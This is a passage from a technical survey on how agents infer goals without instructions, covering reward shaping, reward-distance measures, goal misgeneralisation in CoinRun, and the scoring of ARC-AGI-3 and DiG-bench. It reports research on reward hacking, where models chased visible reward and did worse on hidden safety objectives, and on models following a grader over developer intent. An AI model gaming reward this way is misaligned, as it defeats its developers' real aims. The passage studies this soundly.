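Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. (If the game ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.) The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

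In the gem game, let γ be 1. Let Φ be 0.5 while the player holds the gem, and 0 when the player doesn't hold it or play has ended. Picking up the gem then earns a reward of 0.5, and winning earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the total is still 1. If play ends without a win, the agent loses the 0.5 it gained for the gem. An agent that wrote down this reward function would have understood the goal perfectly, even though its rewards for picking up the gem and for winning differ from the designer's.

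Ng and colleagues also proved that shaping of this form and multiplying the reward by a positive number, alone or together, are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. Without knowing more about the environment, one can't be sure that any other change will preserve it.

### What unlimited data would leave open

More observation may not settle the harmful ambiguities. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what a learner could never determine from various kinds of data, even with an infinite amount. The table gives simplified versions of four of their results.

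| What the learner observes | What it still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best |
| A demonstrator who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Shaping, and how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action |
| The exact total reward of every run that play allows | Shaping that starts from a potential of zero, and rewards for steps that no run reaches |
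| A person's noisy choices between short pieces of play | Rewards for impossible steps |

The third row covers the original gem game. No run reaches the exit without the gem, so even a list of every run and its exact score would not show the reward for exiting without the gem.

The last row is more encouraging because a short piece of play may begin anywhere, including in a state that the agent cannot reach from the start. Someone could show the designer a player arriving at the exit without the gem and ask whether that is better than standing still. An agent in an instruction-free game can't ask the designer anything. Even when models can ask, they don't yet do it well. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) found that they act too early and leave ambiguous requests unresolved.

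A person who makes mistakes at a predictable rate when comparing two pieces of play gives the learner more information than one who never makes mistakes. People err more often when the two are close in quality, so their error rate shows how much better one is, whereas perfect choices show only which is better.

Ambiguity does no harm if every remaining reward function leads to the same decision. An agent that will only play the original level can infer either goal and still act correctly. Skalse and colleagues show that the ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes, even if all the same states remain reachable. For example, a patch of ice might send the player left or right with equal probability. Whether to step on it depends only on the average reward of the two outcomes, so a learner could assign +10 to left and −10 to right when the true rewards are both 0. If the ice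 on the next level always sends the player left, the learner will value stepping on it at +10 when the true value is 0.

They suggest collecting data from several environments, and adding a side room is one way to do this. Their theorems also assume that the learner correctly models how its data was produced. Real demonstrators rarely fit such a model exactly, so the table shows the most a learner can achieve.

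### Grading an inferred reward

If an agent writes down its idea of the goal, as WorldCoder and Twin do, an evaluator can compare it directly with the designer's, but the comparison is difficult. Subtracting one set of reward values from the other would penalise differences that don't change the best behaviour, such as doubling every reward or adding some kinds of shaping. Checking the inferred reward on recorded play shows only whether it works on that kind of play. Training a new agent on the inferred reward and testing that agent takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward.

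*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a direct measure called EPIC, which works in two steps:

```
C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

EPIC distance  = √((1 − ρ) / 2)
```

The first step converts each reward function R into a standard form, C(R), that is the same for all shaped versions of R. E[...] is an average over randomly drawn states S and S' and actions A. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, and this correlation is unaffected by differences of scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

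EPIC samples pairs of states regardless of whether the agent could move from one to the other. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10-by-10 grid. Pairing the cells gives at least 10,000 transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. An inferred reward may have arbitrary values for the rest, which distort the averages. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced an alternative, DARD, that uses more realistic transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues found that DARD is still sensitive to missing transitions, and designed their own measure for cases with few samples.

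In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) took the environment's rules into account more fully. A STARC distance removes shaping and differences in how reward is divided among an action's outcomes, then rescales both rewards and measures how far apart they are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment. They proved that the distance sets an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case *regret*, meaning the true reward an agent could lose by following the inferred reward instead. EPIC has no such guarantee when regret is measured against the range of rewards an agent could obtain.

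In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. STARC takes more computation because it requires estimating the future reward from each state. Its estimates can also be inaccurate in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two rewards that differed only by shaping. The true distance was 0, on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. The estimates still ranked the five rewards they tried correctly.

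On the original gem level, the STARC distance between "exit" and "gem to exit" is zero. That is correct, since the two goals never conflict there, but an evaluator who used only this distance would score the wrong goal as fully correct. EPIC would give a nonzero distance because it also counts states that the player cannot reach, but these include states that no level will ever make reachable. The evaluator could avoid both problems by computing the STARC distance on the levels that the agent will play next.

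### Competent agents with the wrong goal

The best-known experiment on rival goals used CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported it in 2022, in the same paper as the maze of keys and chests. The agent started at the left of each level and earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which ended the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In testing, the experimenters put it in a random reachable place. The agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

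This is *goal misgeneralisation*. Training rewarded the right goal, and the agent keeps its skills in a new environment, but it pursues a different goal there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses CoinRun to distinguish this from *misspecification*, in which the stated goal is a poor substitute for the intended one.

The success rate alone would have hidden much of the failure. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but an agent that ignored coins would have run into them 55.50% of the time.

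Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins across the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to seek them anywhere.

The agent that seemed to have learned to "run to the right" might instead have learned to head for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. But the part of the agent that estimates how good a situation is gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The agent's behaviour and its estimates pointed to different wrong goals, so an evaluator who examined only one would have got an incomplete answer.

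When training is consistent with more than one goal, the agent's own tendencies determine which it pursues, and these are hard to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger test of a similar kind and found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then gave them 276 pairs of objects to choose between. The choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Agents that first learned to seek one object and then another kept some of their preference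 for the first object's features.

Most of these agents were networks trained from scratch on a single kind of game, and they couldn't revise a wrong goal during play. DeepMind (2022) describes, for example, an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow another player. When that player took the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe its negative reward.

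### The same problem in language models

DeepMind also found a version of the problem in Gopher, a language model. The prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, and in each one the model had to ask for the values of two unknown variables. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when an expression had none, it still asked a redundant question such as "What's 6?" The ten examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something". Gopher had not been trained on this task, so the ambiguity came entirely from the prompt. A player of a game without instructions faces the same ambiguity after a few easy levels.

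More recent models carry over goals from their training text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a model in grid worlds and told it where to go. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the way, but keys that served no purpose also influenced its route. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The maze agent of 2022 also collected useless keys, but it had learned to do so from its own rewards. In a game without instructions, the association would often be a good first guess, so it is hard to distinguish from real inference.

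Models also add goals that nobody had. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested whether language models could name all of a person's goals when a robot knew only some of them. In one problem, the robot knew that one block should end up on another, but not that the person also wanted a second stack and a block in hand. An answer counted as correct only if it named every goal and added none. In one set of problems, a Qwen model identified 88% of all the goals and 75% of the hidden ones. The study suggests that added goals may explain why models could identify this many goals and still get many answers wrong.

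High reward is also weak evidence that an agent has inferred the intended goal when the reward omits part of that goal. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, including their hidden objectives, into text. Leading and mid-sized models earned high visible reward but did worse on the hidden objectives. Further training on the visible reward widened the gap, because the models settled on a strategy that already earned reward before they had found a safer one. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task, so an evaluator can also misinterpret a good result on the hidden objective.

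### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Hidden objectives are easier to infer if the agent considers how its reward was chosen. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, chosen with particular situations in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the underlying assumption that designers tend to choose a reward that produces behaviour they actually want *in the training environment*.

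Suppose a designer writes "gem to exit" for a room without a vase. A designer who cares about vases would write the same thing as one who doesn't, so the agent can't learn from it whether this designer cares about vases. If the agent assigned the two possibilities equal probability before, it still does.

Now suppose the room had a vase on the shortest path. A designer who cared about the vase would probably have seen it break and changed the reward. If such a designer had only a 10% chance of leaving the reward unchanged, and one who didn't care would always leave it unchanged, then seeing an unchanged reward lowers the agent's belief that the designer cares from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.09.

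The agent has the same written goal in both cases. But when it enters a new room with a vase, an agent from the vase-free room has good reason to take the two-move detour, and the other agent has much less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method produces such cautious plans, and it helped reduce side effects in their experiments. However, it requires a stated reward to interpret and an agent that can consider vases as something a designer might care about.

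### When finding out has a price

On the side-room level, an agent can also be cautious about the win condition. Fetching the gem first wins in six moves under either goal. Trying the exit first takes four moves if "exit" is right and twelve if the agent has to go back for the gem. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, that averages 7.2 moves. An agent that minimizes expected moves on this level will therefore fetch the gem first and won't learn whether the gem was required.

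Trying the exit takes an extra 1.2 moves on average. On each later level with the same layout, knowing the answer saves two moves with probability 0.6, or 1.2 moves on average. The expected savings therefore equal the extra moves if there is one more such level and exceed them if there are two or more. A player of an unfamiliar game can't make this calculation because it doesn't know how many levels remain or what they look like.

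*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a purer form of the problem, in which the agent sees a reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty. Even when the agent chooses among only a few options with unknown rewards, calculating the exact value of that information is intractable, so the paper proposes rules of thumb instead.

Settings that penalize the agent for observing its reward are a special case of monitored Markov decision processes, in which a monitor sometimes hides the reward. A common way to encourage exploration is to have the agent assume that anything it hasn't tried is highly rewarding. *Beyond Optimism* shows how this fails when there is a small coin nearby, a large one further away, and a button that reveals what coins are worth but carries a penalty. The agent assumes that both coins are highly rewarding, so it takes the nearer one. Since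 it didn't press the button, it never learns that the other coin is worth more.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if, for example, the reward is never observable. If two goals differ only in rewards the agent never sees, playing more levels won't help it tell them apart. A game that reports only completed levels, for instance, gives the agent no evidence of how the owner feels about the vase.

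### Levels on which rival goals disagree

An evaluator who wants to know which goal an agent has inferred therefore needs a level where the rival goals call for different actions. A low score there is still ambiguous, because the agent may just have failed to cope with the new layout, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how well their agents did on levels where the goals call for the same actions, and how well they scored on the wrong goal. An agent that reaches the exit promptly without the gem has a different problem from one that wanders around the side room.

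Success can also be ambiguous. An agent that fetches the gem on the side-room level may know that it needs the gem, or may only be fetching it in case it does. Taking this precaution requires more moves when the gem is further away. The table shows the moves needed by an agent that gives "exit" a probability of 0.6, as the side room becomes a longer corridor.

| Steps from the main path to the gem | Fetch the gem first | Try the exit first (average) |
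|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 14 | 10.4 |

When the gem is three or more steps away, an unsure agent that wants to save moves will try the exit first, while one that is certain it needs the gem will still fetch it. If the agent tries the exit and turns back for the gem as soon as nothing happens, that suggests it had a second goal in mind and was testing the first, as Twin does with its tentative goals. An evaluation that counts only total moves would miss this behavior.

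When the agent is a language model, the evaluator can sometimes change the model's beliefs instead of changing the map. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares models that do what their developer intends with models that do whatever they think a grader will reward. The two usually behave alike, because graders mostly reward what developers want. When a model comes to believe that the grader rewards something different from what the developer wants, its behaviour shows which of them it follows.

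All these tests work only if the evaluator thinks of the right rival goal. The side-room level separates "exit" from "gem to exit", but an agent that believes it must also break any vase it finds would still play the level perfectly, because the level has no vase.

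## Scoring an agent that was given no instructions

An evaluator with one agent and one gem game can read through the moves and argue about what the agent was trying to do. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games with several levels each, so it summarizes the results as a percentage. DiG-bench, a set of text games from August 2026, uses the number of games won. Both benchmarks hide the rules and the win condition, but their scores mostly reflect things other than goal inference.

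### What a player of ARC-AGI-3 sees and does

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Nothing changes until the player acts. The game then returns a new grid, or a short sequence of grids if something is moving across the screen.

There are at most seven actions, plus a reset. According to ARC Prize's documentation, four correspond to up, down, left and right, a fifth has a game-specific use such as rotating or picking up, a sixth clicks on a cell, and the seventh is undo. Each game uses only some of these and shows the player which ones. If clicking is available, the player still has to find out which of the 4,096 cells respond.

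The only information the prompt gives about the goal is the instruction to win, and the pictures reveal little more. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, designers could rely on a player knowing that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, that things fall and bounce, and that some things act with intent. They could not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures of things like keys, or conventions such as green for "go". These restrictions remove most of the cues that led Dubey and colleagues' players to fetch the key before trying the door.

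The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The design rules call for at least six levels per game, and the public games average about seven, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* entry in a Stanford measurement database. Designers also had to show that each new game differed enough from existing ones. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

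The other 110 games are secret. The Foundation keeps 55 "fully private" games for its competition and tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" ones, which could leak because the models run on outside servers.

### Keeping out lucky wins

A player who wins by pressing buttons at random has inferred nothing, so the Foundation ran random players on every game before accepting it. One check ran for up to 50,000 steps to find levels that could be completed by accident. In a longer check of a million steps, the random player had to complete no level after the tutorial.

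The Foundation also mapped levels as graphs. Each node is a game state, and each edge is an action leading from one state to another. A program explores outward from the start, merging routes that arrive at the same state, until it has covered the level or run out of time. The Foundation can use the graph to calculate, or at least bound, the probability that a random player wins. It accepted a level only if that probability was no more than 1 in 10,000.

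*ARC-AGI-3* makes an exception for first levels, which are tutorials that random players will sometimes complete by chance. It gives the probability of this for the first level of the game ls20 as exactly 1 in 355, about 28 times the threshold. The gem game could only be a tutorial, because a random player would win one time in 256 even if it ended after four moves.

The exemption is reasonable for a tutorial, but awkward for evaluating how agents infer goals. The first level is the only one that an agent starts without having seen a win in that game, and also the one where a win is most likely to be luck.

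Random play is also easier to guard against than systematic search. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition trained a network to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those first. The runner-up built a map of the states it had visited. Both searched for a win without knowing what one would look like, and both cleared levels that a random player would almost never clear. The benchmark guards against such methods mainly by counting actions.

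### From action counts to a percentage

The score is called *Relative Human Action Efficiency*, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). Let h be the number of actions that people needed for a level and a the number that the agent needed. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k:

```
Level score:      S = (h / a)²          but at most 1.15
                  S = 0                 if the agent did not finish the level

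Game score:       E = (1×S1 + 2×S2 + ... + n×Sn) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)

but at most
                      (1 + 2 + ... + k) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)

Benchmark score:  the average of E over all games
```

Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted actions. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% of the marks for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight because an agent can sometimes get through early ones by luck.

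Take a game with five levels and an agent that fails the last one.

| Level (also its weight) | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the agent scores (1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1) / 15 = 36.7%. If the level score were h / a without the square, the agent would score 46.7%.

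An agent that completes four of the five levels can score at most 10 / 15 = 66.7%. This limit doesn't change the score here, but it would lower the score of an agent that beat people comfortably on the first four levels. Scoring 1.15 on each of those levels would give that agent 76.7% without the limit and 66.7% with it.

Only actions sent to the game count toward the score. An agent can think for an hour, or try ten thousand moves in a simulator it wrote, without adding to its action count. Resets do count, at least in Docs.rs' *arc-agi-rs 0.1.0*, which translates the official scoring code into another programming language.

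*ARC-AGI-3* gives two conflicting maximums for a level score. Its printed formula limits the ratio h / a to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of up to 1.15² = 1.3225, but the text beside the formula gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the current documentation, also states that an agent that beats the human count "can receive at most 1.15". The toolkit's release notes from ARC Prize (2026) describe a change in April that raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%, and the translated code squares the ratio before applying the limit. The printed formula is therefore almost certainly a mistake. For a level that takes people 20 actions and an agent 18, it would give 123% instead of the actual score of 115%.

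If the limit is applied in the right place, an agent that uses about 7% fewer actions than people gets the maximum score, and an agent that uses half as many actions as people gets the same score.

### How little the first guess counts

The first level contributes 1/15 of the score in a five-level game and 1/28 in a seven-level game. An agent that is very bad at guessing goals could pass this tutorial level by trying everything, work out the goal from what made it win, and lose less than 4% of the total score in a seven-level game.

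Since April, high scores on some levels can also make up for low scores on others. Suppose an agent earns 1.15 on every level of a five-level game except the second, where it takes five times as many actions as people do. Its score is (13 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.04) / 15, which is just over 1, so it gets 100%. Under the new limit, a score of 100% therefore doesn't always mean that the agent beat every level at or above the median human's efficiency, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes it that way.

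A slow start can also lower a score far more than the weights suggest. To save money on testing, *ARC-AGI-3* stops an agent that exceeds five times the human action count on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that slow would have earned at most 4% for the level. But the levels come in order, so an agent stopped on level 1 never reaches level 2. For example, an agent might take 60 actions to work out a tutorial that people finish in 10, then play exactly as well as people do. It would score 93.5% on a five-level game without the limit, but with the limit its run ends after 50 actions and it scores 0.

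### What "humans score 100%" means

The human figures come from sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants and does not explain the difference. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game. Staff prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes, and the attempt ended after 30.

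The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten or so people who tried it finished every level on their own. It revised or dropped the other games. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means only that at least two people finished each game. A typical person might not finish every game, or even most of them.

The results for the public games, which are the easier ones, show how much those claims differ. The attempts in ARC Prize's table add up to 342, of which 145 (42%) were complete solutions. All ten players of r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. On su15, 3 of 13 players completed all nine levels and the median player completed three, which would limit that player's score to 6/45, or 13%. People might have done better with more time or a larger bonus, since unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of only 5.9 minutes.

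The human count h also comes only from people who succeeded. For each level, the Foundation takes the median number of actions among everyone who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people did. Only two people completed the last level of bp35, so the standard for that level is the count of whichever one used more actions. The baseline can come from a different person on each level, so any one person may not have played a whole game at that pace.

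Until April, the standard was the second-best player's action count on each level. ARC Prize switched to the median after finding at least one level where an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to match, however well a player did afterwards. The median is less sensitive to one lucky run, though it cannot help much on levels that only two people finished.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a comment on a discussion forum, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", because the metric guarantees a high human score. That is too harsh on the selection itself. A game that nobody can win would be no use for showing what AI systems lack, and the Foundation is open about its rule. But momom2 is right that the 100% follows from how the Foundation chose the games and the baseline, so it isn't a finding about people. An AI system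 that scores 100% has done something that most participants did not do.

### DiG-bench and its seventy small worlds

*DiG-bench* criticizes ARC-AGI-3 for conflating discovery with visual perception, so its own 70 games are made of text. The player sees a short string, usually on one line, and each action is a single character. Most games have fewer than ten actions. The games have between 1 and 16 levels, with limits on steps per level and on lives.

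The mechanisms can be strange. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. In a third, the player learns to build a bridge by activating an `n`, but then meets a barrier, `vvv`, that is three characters wide and too wide for the bridge to cross. The player has to discover that standing on a `~` makes the bridge three times as long, then carry the `~` to the barrier.

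A player can find this out in *creative mode*, a sandbox that many of the games include. Its rules are the same as the real game's or similar, but steps there don't count against the level's limit. It usually starts from a different position, so the player can't solve the level in the sandbox and copy the solution. DiG-bench scores an agent only on whether it wins the game, not on efficiency, so the agent can experiment as much as it likes within the step limit.

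Players are told at the start that they advance "by reaching certain states" and must work out which ones. The prompt for models also has a slot for a short description of each game, labelled as giving the objective but not the rules. DiG-bench states elsewhere that players are not told the win condition, so the objective given is presumably general, such as completing all the levels. Anyone using the games to study goal inference should check these descriptions, because a single revealing word would spoil the test.

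Every game had at least one human winner on a first attempt. The organisers recruited players through professional networks and puzzle communities, encouraged them to use pen and paper, and used their results only to confirm that the games were winnable. Some plays lasted more than an hour.

Eight models played all 70 games without extra software. The strongest, Claude Opus 5, won 50, and the weakest won one. On the 20 hardest games, all eight together won nine. Prime Agent, a harness, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Opus 5, but it did no better than Opus 5 alone on the 20 hardest games here. Doing well on one set of games without instructions evidently does not guarantee doing well on another.

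### Telling the model everything

Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. The researchers then ran it again with a short, plain-language description of how each game worked and what counted as winning, but no strategy or sequence of moves. This time it won 69 games and completed seven of the eight levels in the remaining one, up from two. It also almost stopped using creative mode, presumably because it had nothing left to find out.

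This strong result shows that Gemini could read the strings, keep track of the game and plan well enough to win nearly everything once it had the description. It had failed before because it couldn't work out what was going on by itself. But the description contained both the rules and the win condition, so the experiment can't show which of the two Gemini had failed to find. Liu's notes on the 56 text worlds don't answer that question either.

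Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports something similar, though less carefully. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by itself and 96.42 with manuals that another model had written while playing the same games. The manuals listed mechanics, dangers and hypotheses. Nobody controlled what went into them, so some of the gain may come from notes on how to get through particular levels. Bedi also works for a company that sells the software involved.

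### How much of the difficulty is seeing

DiG-bench also rewrites five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games in March, cleared every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, although the medians were almost the same (24 and 23).

The comparison doesn't establish that the rest of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty was visual. Some of the original puzzles are spatial, and the researchers say they could not reproduce that logic exactly in a string. Translating a puzzle into text can also make it easier to solve as well as easier to see. The comparison used the best run on each of five public games.

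A cleaner test would keep the game and change only the format. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of ls20, which takes people about ten actions:

- With the grid as 4,096 numbers, the model used up between 200 and 300 actions and did not finish.
- With a picture of the same grid, it finished in 12 to 24.
- With the picture and a description of the terrain and gauges, it took 12.
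- When it could also write and run code, it took 6.

Banwait ran each version once, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap between the first version and the others is large. The last two versions helped the model with the rules as well as with perception, because picking out "terrain" and "gauges" in a description is a first step in working out the rules.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game tr87 by itself and 97.1% inside a harness from Duke University. The harness let the model process the frames with its own code, and code that finds the objects in a grid of numbers handles part of the perception for the model. The result therefore doesn't rule out perception as the limit, though *ARC-AGI-3* presents it as clear evidence against that explanation.

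### Winning with the wrong explanation

The Foundation has the data to separate the actions people use to learn a game from those they use to win it. It estimated the fewest actions each game requires of someone who already understands it. Subtracting that estimate from the number of actions in the best first attempt gives roughly the number used for learning. RHAE does not use this difference, which would still combine the actions used to learn the rules with those used to learn the goal.

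Measuring efficiency now reveals less about the best models than the designers expected. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's mechanics at all tends to play about as efficiently as people. Its score therefore depends mostly on how many levels it finishes.

An agent can finish a level while misunderstanding how it works. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) compares how people and a small open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, play the game ls20. The player has to reach a goal that opens only when a figure in the corner, the "key", matches the figure on the goal. Stepping on a white plus rotates the key. In one run, the model stepped on the plus, decided that it had collected the plus, and walked to the goal. The key happened to match by then, so the goal opened. The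 model realised only later that it had never collected anything.

In two other runs, the model thought that matching the key would win the level. The level needs one turn of the key, but the model made five in one run and nine in the other. The key has four orientations, so the extra turns were one and two full circles. Unlike the wrong rule in the first run, this wrong goal lowered the score because it led the model to waste actions.

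After first turning the key, 9 of 18 players turned it again before going to the goal, even when this undid a match. Aioanei and colleagues suggest that these players may have wanted to understand the tile, but acknowledge that the recordings cannot show their motives. Even if the players were testing an idea, RHAE penalises the extra turns unless they save actions later.

### Controls that would separate the causes

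Twin's agent has to write both `step`, its account of the rules, and `goal_reached`, its account of the goal. An evaluator could find out what an agent is missing by testing it with neither function supplied, only `step`, only `goal_reached`, or both. DiG-bench's experiment covers the first and last of these conditions.

The table keeps Gemini's results for those two and fills in the middle rows with invented numbers for three imaginary agents.

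| What the evaluator supplies | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The goal | 66 | 20 | 20 |
| The rules | 20 | 66 | 20 |
| Both | 69 | 69 | 69 |

DiG-bench's control does not distinguish between an agent that learns rules well but infers goals poorly, an agent that infers goals well but learns rules poorly, and an agent that cannot use knowledge of the rules or the goal without having both.

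The middle rows matter because the two kinds of knowledge interact. An agent that knows the goal also knows which rules are worth learning, and an agent with a working simulator can list the states it could reach and identify those that look like wins. Learn2Play Bench already tests agents that know the goal but not the rules. Its games differ from those in DiG-bench, so one result cannot be subtracted from the other. All four conditions have to use the same games and model.

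Telling the agent the goal without revealing how the game works takes some care. "Carry the yellow square to the green one" states the goal of the gem game, but it also reveals that the player can carry the yellow square. It would be safer to let the agent submit any grid and tell it only whether that grid wins. A simulator can also reveal the goal. If it loads the next level after a win, as the real game does, the agent can search for the goal as the GVGAI planners did. The evaluator's version would have to return an ordinary grid after a win and continue the same level.

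Testing perception requires a separate comparison. An agent given both functions could play the same levels from a picture, from a grid of numbers and from a list of objects. Differences between those runs would come from how the agent takes in the state. Failures that remain in the easiest format would come from planning, memory or carelessness in carrying out a plan.

Repeated runs are essential, because an agent that failed once might have succeeded on a second try without help. Aioanei and colleagues restored the game and the model's conversation at four points in plays that later failed, and let the model continue ten times from each. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations without help. An evaluator who had supplied the goal at those points and counted 19 successes might have credited the hint for all of them.

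These controls measure goal inference indirectly, by how much the agent gains when it doesn't have to infer the goal. An evaluator can also ask the agent to write down what it thinks the goal is and how confident it is, on the first level of each game and before any win. The evaluator would store the answer and test it on a prepared set of states, including some that distinguish between likely rival goals, such as standing on the exit without the gem. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* collects similar evidence from people and matches their spoken guesses to the actions and feedback that occurred around the same time.

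It matters when an agent's answers are recorded. DiG-bench asks agents in harnesses to describe the objective after the game is over, and by then an agent that won has seen the answer on every level. Twin recorded its predictions in advance but could check them only on states it later visited.

Asking may also change how the agent plays. When Aioanei and colleagues trained their model to check its rules more often, it completed fewer levels in the same time. Some runs should therefore omit the question, to show whether asking made a difference. Each game has only one first win, so the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 would supply 135 such answers per run, some from tutorials that the agent was about to win by luck.

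## How current systems score and what the surrounding software contributes

Leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and one scored 100% in December. The models improved greatly in between, but the software around them (the harness) also changed, and some of the best-known scores come from the easier public games. The table therefore lists the games and harness used for each score.

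The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on its semi-private games and competition entries on its fully private ones. Its *standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface. A *provider adapter* also lets a model use memory features that its developer built.

| Date | System | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Stochastic Goose | Preview games | Its own program | 12.58% |
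| March 2026 | Leading models | Semi-private | Standard | Under 1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with two memory settings on | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
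| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private (assumed) | Standard | 81.2% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private (assumed) | Standard | 70.3% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private (assumed) | Provider adapter | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private (assumed) | Standard | 49.8% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private (assumed) | Provider adapter | 97.5% |
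| December 2026 | Tufa Labs' competition entry | Fully private | Its own, offline | 72.56% |

The December scores come from a news report, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which does not name the games the commercial models played. ARC Prize's earlier leaderboard scores for commercial models came from the semi-private games, so I have assumed in the table that the December scores did too.

Stochastic Goose, a search program, won the 2025 preview. According to a blog post, *The Game I Cannot Play* (2026), the runner-up scored 6.71%, and none of the top three entries used a language model. The preview came before the current games and scoring formula, so its scores are not on the same scale as later ones.

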